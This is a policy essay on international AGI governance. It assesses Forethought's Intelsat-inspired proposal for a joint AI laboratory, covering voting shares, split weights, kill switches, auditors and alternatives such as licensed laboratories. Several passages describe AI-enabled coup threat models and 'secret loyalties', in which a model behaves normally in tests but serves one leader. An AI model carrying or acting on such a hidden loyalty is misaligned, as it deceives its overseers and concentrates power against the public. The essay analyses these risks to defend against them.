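Control could also pass to a few people inside the project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats concentration within a leading project as a different problem from concentration between projects. An international council may prevent one country from dominating but still know little about how the director uses the newest model.

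Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems loyal to one leader could do much of these people's work instead. Developers might also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served a particular person when it mattered. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

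They warn about systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. A model trained at 10^26 FLOP with current methods would probably fall short of that, since larger models already exist. But as methods improved, a fixed ceiling on computation would offer less and less protection against a coup.

With only one project, mistakes and misconduct would also be harder to detect. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competitors have the expertise and incentive to expose one another's failures, and may publish safety research to look more responsible. A sole laboratory would lack these checks, and few outsiders would know enough about its models to find a secret loyalty.

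The effect on the risk of theft is less clear. A single project has fewer security systems to protect and could spend more on each, but it would attract more determined attacks. If it became very large, it might also have more staff and buildings than several small projects combined. International membership also makes security harder. A reader in the online discussion *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project.

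Countries outside the laboratory would have no control over its lead. Forethought's plan has nine founding members, chosen because they already share intelligence with the United States or are important to chip production. Forethought concedes that this membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Its *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case: if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could in practice become an unelected world government.

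### What Intelsat did

Forethought bases its plan on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes how the United States shared control of a technology in which it was far ahead. The government wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it expected a system owned by the telephone company AT&T to serve mainly rich countries.

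The founding members signed interim agreements in 1964. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

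Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system, handed over management by 1979. This is encouraging evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its control and later give up more.

The United States accepted this partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. European governments could sign an unfavourable interim deal in 1964 knowing that they would have more bargaining power when the permanent one was negotiated. In a joint AI laboratory, by contrast, if one member controlled the laboratory and its lead grew, the other members might lose bargaining power over time. Forethought's draft treaty lets the permanent agreement wait until five years after the project develops AGI, or until 2045 if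 that comes sooner. The other members could then be negotiating when they had the least bargaining power.

Intelsat also faced competition, first from a small rival system that the Soviet Union launched in 1971, then from domestic and regional satellites, and later from fibre-optic cables. Customers could eventually go elsewhere, whereas a compute cap would forbid anyone from building an alternative to the laboratory. Armed forces didn't depend on Intelsat because they kept their own satellites for secret communications, and nobody could have used a telephone satellite to take over the organisation that owned it.

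### Would the safeguards hold?

#### Votes and vetoes

Forethought's proposed project would give the United States 52% of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the American government could make them alone. Major decisions, including releasing weights, deploying a model and choosing the company that develops it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine).

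The list of major decisions does not include the size of the next training run or the use of a model inside the project. A general policy on when to build more powerful models needs two thirds of the votes, and that policy may limit the size of runs. Listing both decisions explicitly would be safer, because a director or a government could misuse a model that the project had never deployed to the public.

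The share of votes is also uncertain, because companies may buy up to 23% of the equity but may not vote. If they bought all of it and the count left their shares out, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then reach two thirds alone, and only the rule about six founding members would restrain it.

A veto for each major member would protect the others better, but could paralyse the laboratory. Forethought prefers its coalition to a UN project partly because the Security Council might reach a stalemate. But when members are deciding whether to allow a dangerous training run, a stalemate is the safer result. A sensible rule would require broad agreement to start a larger run and let a few members stop one. The power to stop runs would also need limits, since a member could threaten to use it to win unrelated concessions.

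#### Split weights and several sites

Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and giving each of the nine founding members part of the key, if this proves technically feasible. Six members would have to cooperate to decrypt the weights. This protects a stored copy but works less well while the model is running, because the chips need the weights in usable form and someone has physical access to those chips. Splitting the key also would not stop authorised staff from misusing the model.

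Spreading the data centres between countries gives limited protection against seizure. Under the plan, half the computing capacity would be in the United States. If the American government seized that half, the lost capacity would equal only about eight months of progress in methods, at a threefold yearly rate. It could also make up the difference by running the same training job for twice as long. The sites would have to be much smaller to make seizure unattractive, but each additional site would be another target for theft.

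The founding members would also have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. A switch could interrupt a seizure if it worked before the host disabled it. It would not stop anyone from using a copy of the weights already moved to another data centre, so the members would need to detect copying quickly.

#### Auditors

Outside auditors could replace some of the scrutiny that competitors provide. A joint laboratory could face the same audits as any other developer under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty. To look for secret loyalties, the auditors would need access to the training data and weights. They would also need records of who used the model inside the project and for what.

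At least two teams should independently audit the laboratory's models for hidden instructions, preferably teams from countries that distrust each other. A single team might miss a hidden instruction or agree to ignore it. Even with several teams, current tests can't rule out a secret loyalty. Forethought warns that checks on a sole project would be easier to abandon than competition between projects, because the project wouldn't need the checks to survive. The auditors' powers and budget should therefore not depend on the laboratory's director or on one government.

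#### Military limits and guaranteed access

A ban on military use would reduce the advantage of whichever member dominated the laboratory. Military use would be hard to define, since a model that finds faults in civilian software can also find them in an enemy's. The ban would be easiest to enforce if the model stayed on the laboratory's computers, where auditors could inspect the requests. If a defence ministry had its own copy, compliance would depend on the ministry's honesty.

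Forethought's promise of access is also weak. Non-members could use only the models that the project chose to offer, and would have no say in the choice. The plan reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of the world's people would get about 0.08% of the total equity. A stronger guarantee would give every compliant country access to a model within, say, six months of the auditors' approval.

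Access through competing companies would also help. Forethought suggests that a central project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The project could also be barred from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. These rules would reduce its commercial and political influence, but people inside the project would still see and use the newest model first.

### Compared with what?

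#### Today's companies

Replacing today's leading companies with one laboratory would widen the gap between the leader and everyone else. Judging by Ho and colleagues' 2025 figures, the leading companies are probably months apart, whereas a hundredfold exemption would create a lead of years. Customers and governments would also no longer be able to switch to a similar model from a competitor.

A joint laboratory could, however, improve public control. Critics object that the MIRI draft's monitoring and centralised computing could serve authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that, on the current course, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers could control it, that control might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". A council of several governments would be better, provided it really controlled the laboratory's staff.

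But Scher and colleagues are defending a halt, and their treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence while people build institutions that could govern it. A joint laboratory that went on to build superintelligence would need those institutions to exist already, so only part of their argument applies to it.

#### A cap with no exemption

If nobody may exceed the cap, no new project can gain a hundredfold advantage, and there is no new model above the cap for a host government to seize or thieves to steal. Almost every worry about concentrated capability is greater with a joint laboratory than with a cap that has no exemptions.

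Companies with grandfathered models are the exception. A joint laboratory limited to 10^26 FLOP would have a fifth of the computation used to train a private model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although better methods might make up the difference. The laboratory could then offer governments and researchers a publicly controlled alternative to the companies' old models. Independent access to the old models would achieve much of this without creating a new lead in capability, so this benefit is a weak reason for an exemption.

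#### Several licensed laboratories

A treaty could instead license, say, four laboratories in different countries and limit each to 10^26 FLOP. The laboratories could check one another's results, and a government that captured one would still face three others with similar models. If one director misused a model or refused access to a customer, the others could respond. A single joint laboratory is clearly worse on these points.

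Replacing the four laboratories with one would reduce the risk of racing and leave fewer copies of powerful models to protect. The essay *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain when development is spread out. A common ceiling would limit the race, because no laboratory could get ahead by training a larger model. The laboratories could still compete over methods and cut back on testing to finish first, so the same auditors would need the power to pause all four.

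Four laboratories would also do little for countries that had none. Each laboratory would have the same hundredfold advantage over developers under the cap. Competition among the four might lower prices and make access more reliable, but they could also agree to exclude a country that all their governments disliked.

Forethought's views on a single project depend heavily on the alternative. In 2024 it guessed, with great uncertainty, that a single Western project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power. In its 2026 proposal, it tentatively preferred an international project to an American government project, regulated companies or a UN project. The two positions are compatible if international control sufficiently reduces the danger that one government or a few staff will take over, but the 52% American vote makes it doubtful that it would.

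Several laboratories with a common ceiling seem the better choice while their models are no more dangerous than those companies already have. A single laboratory could become preferable if one stolen or uncontrolled model might cause a catastrophe, because each additional laboratory would add to the risk of theft or loss of control. Having no exemption would also become more attractive, since it avoids both that added risk and a monopoly.
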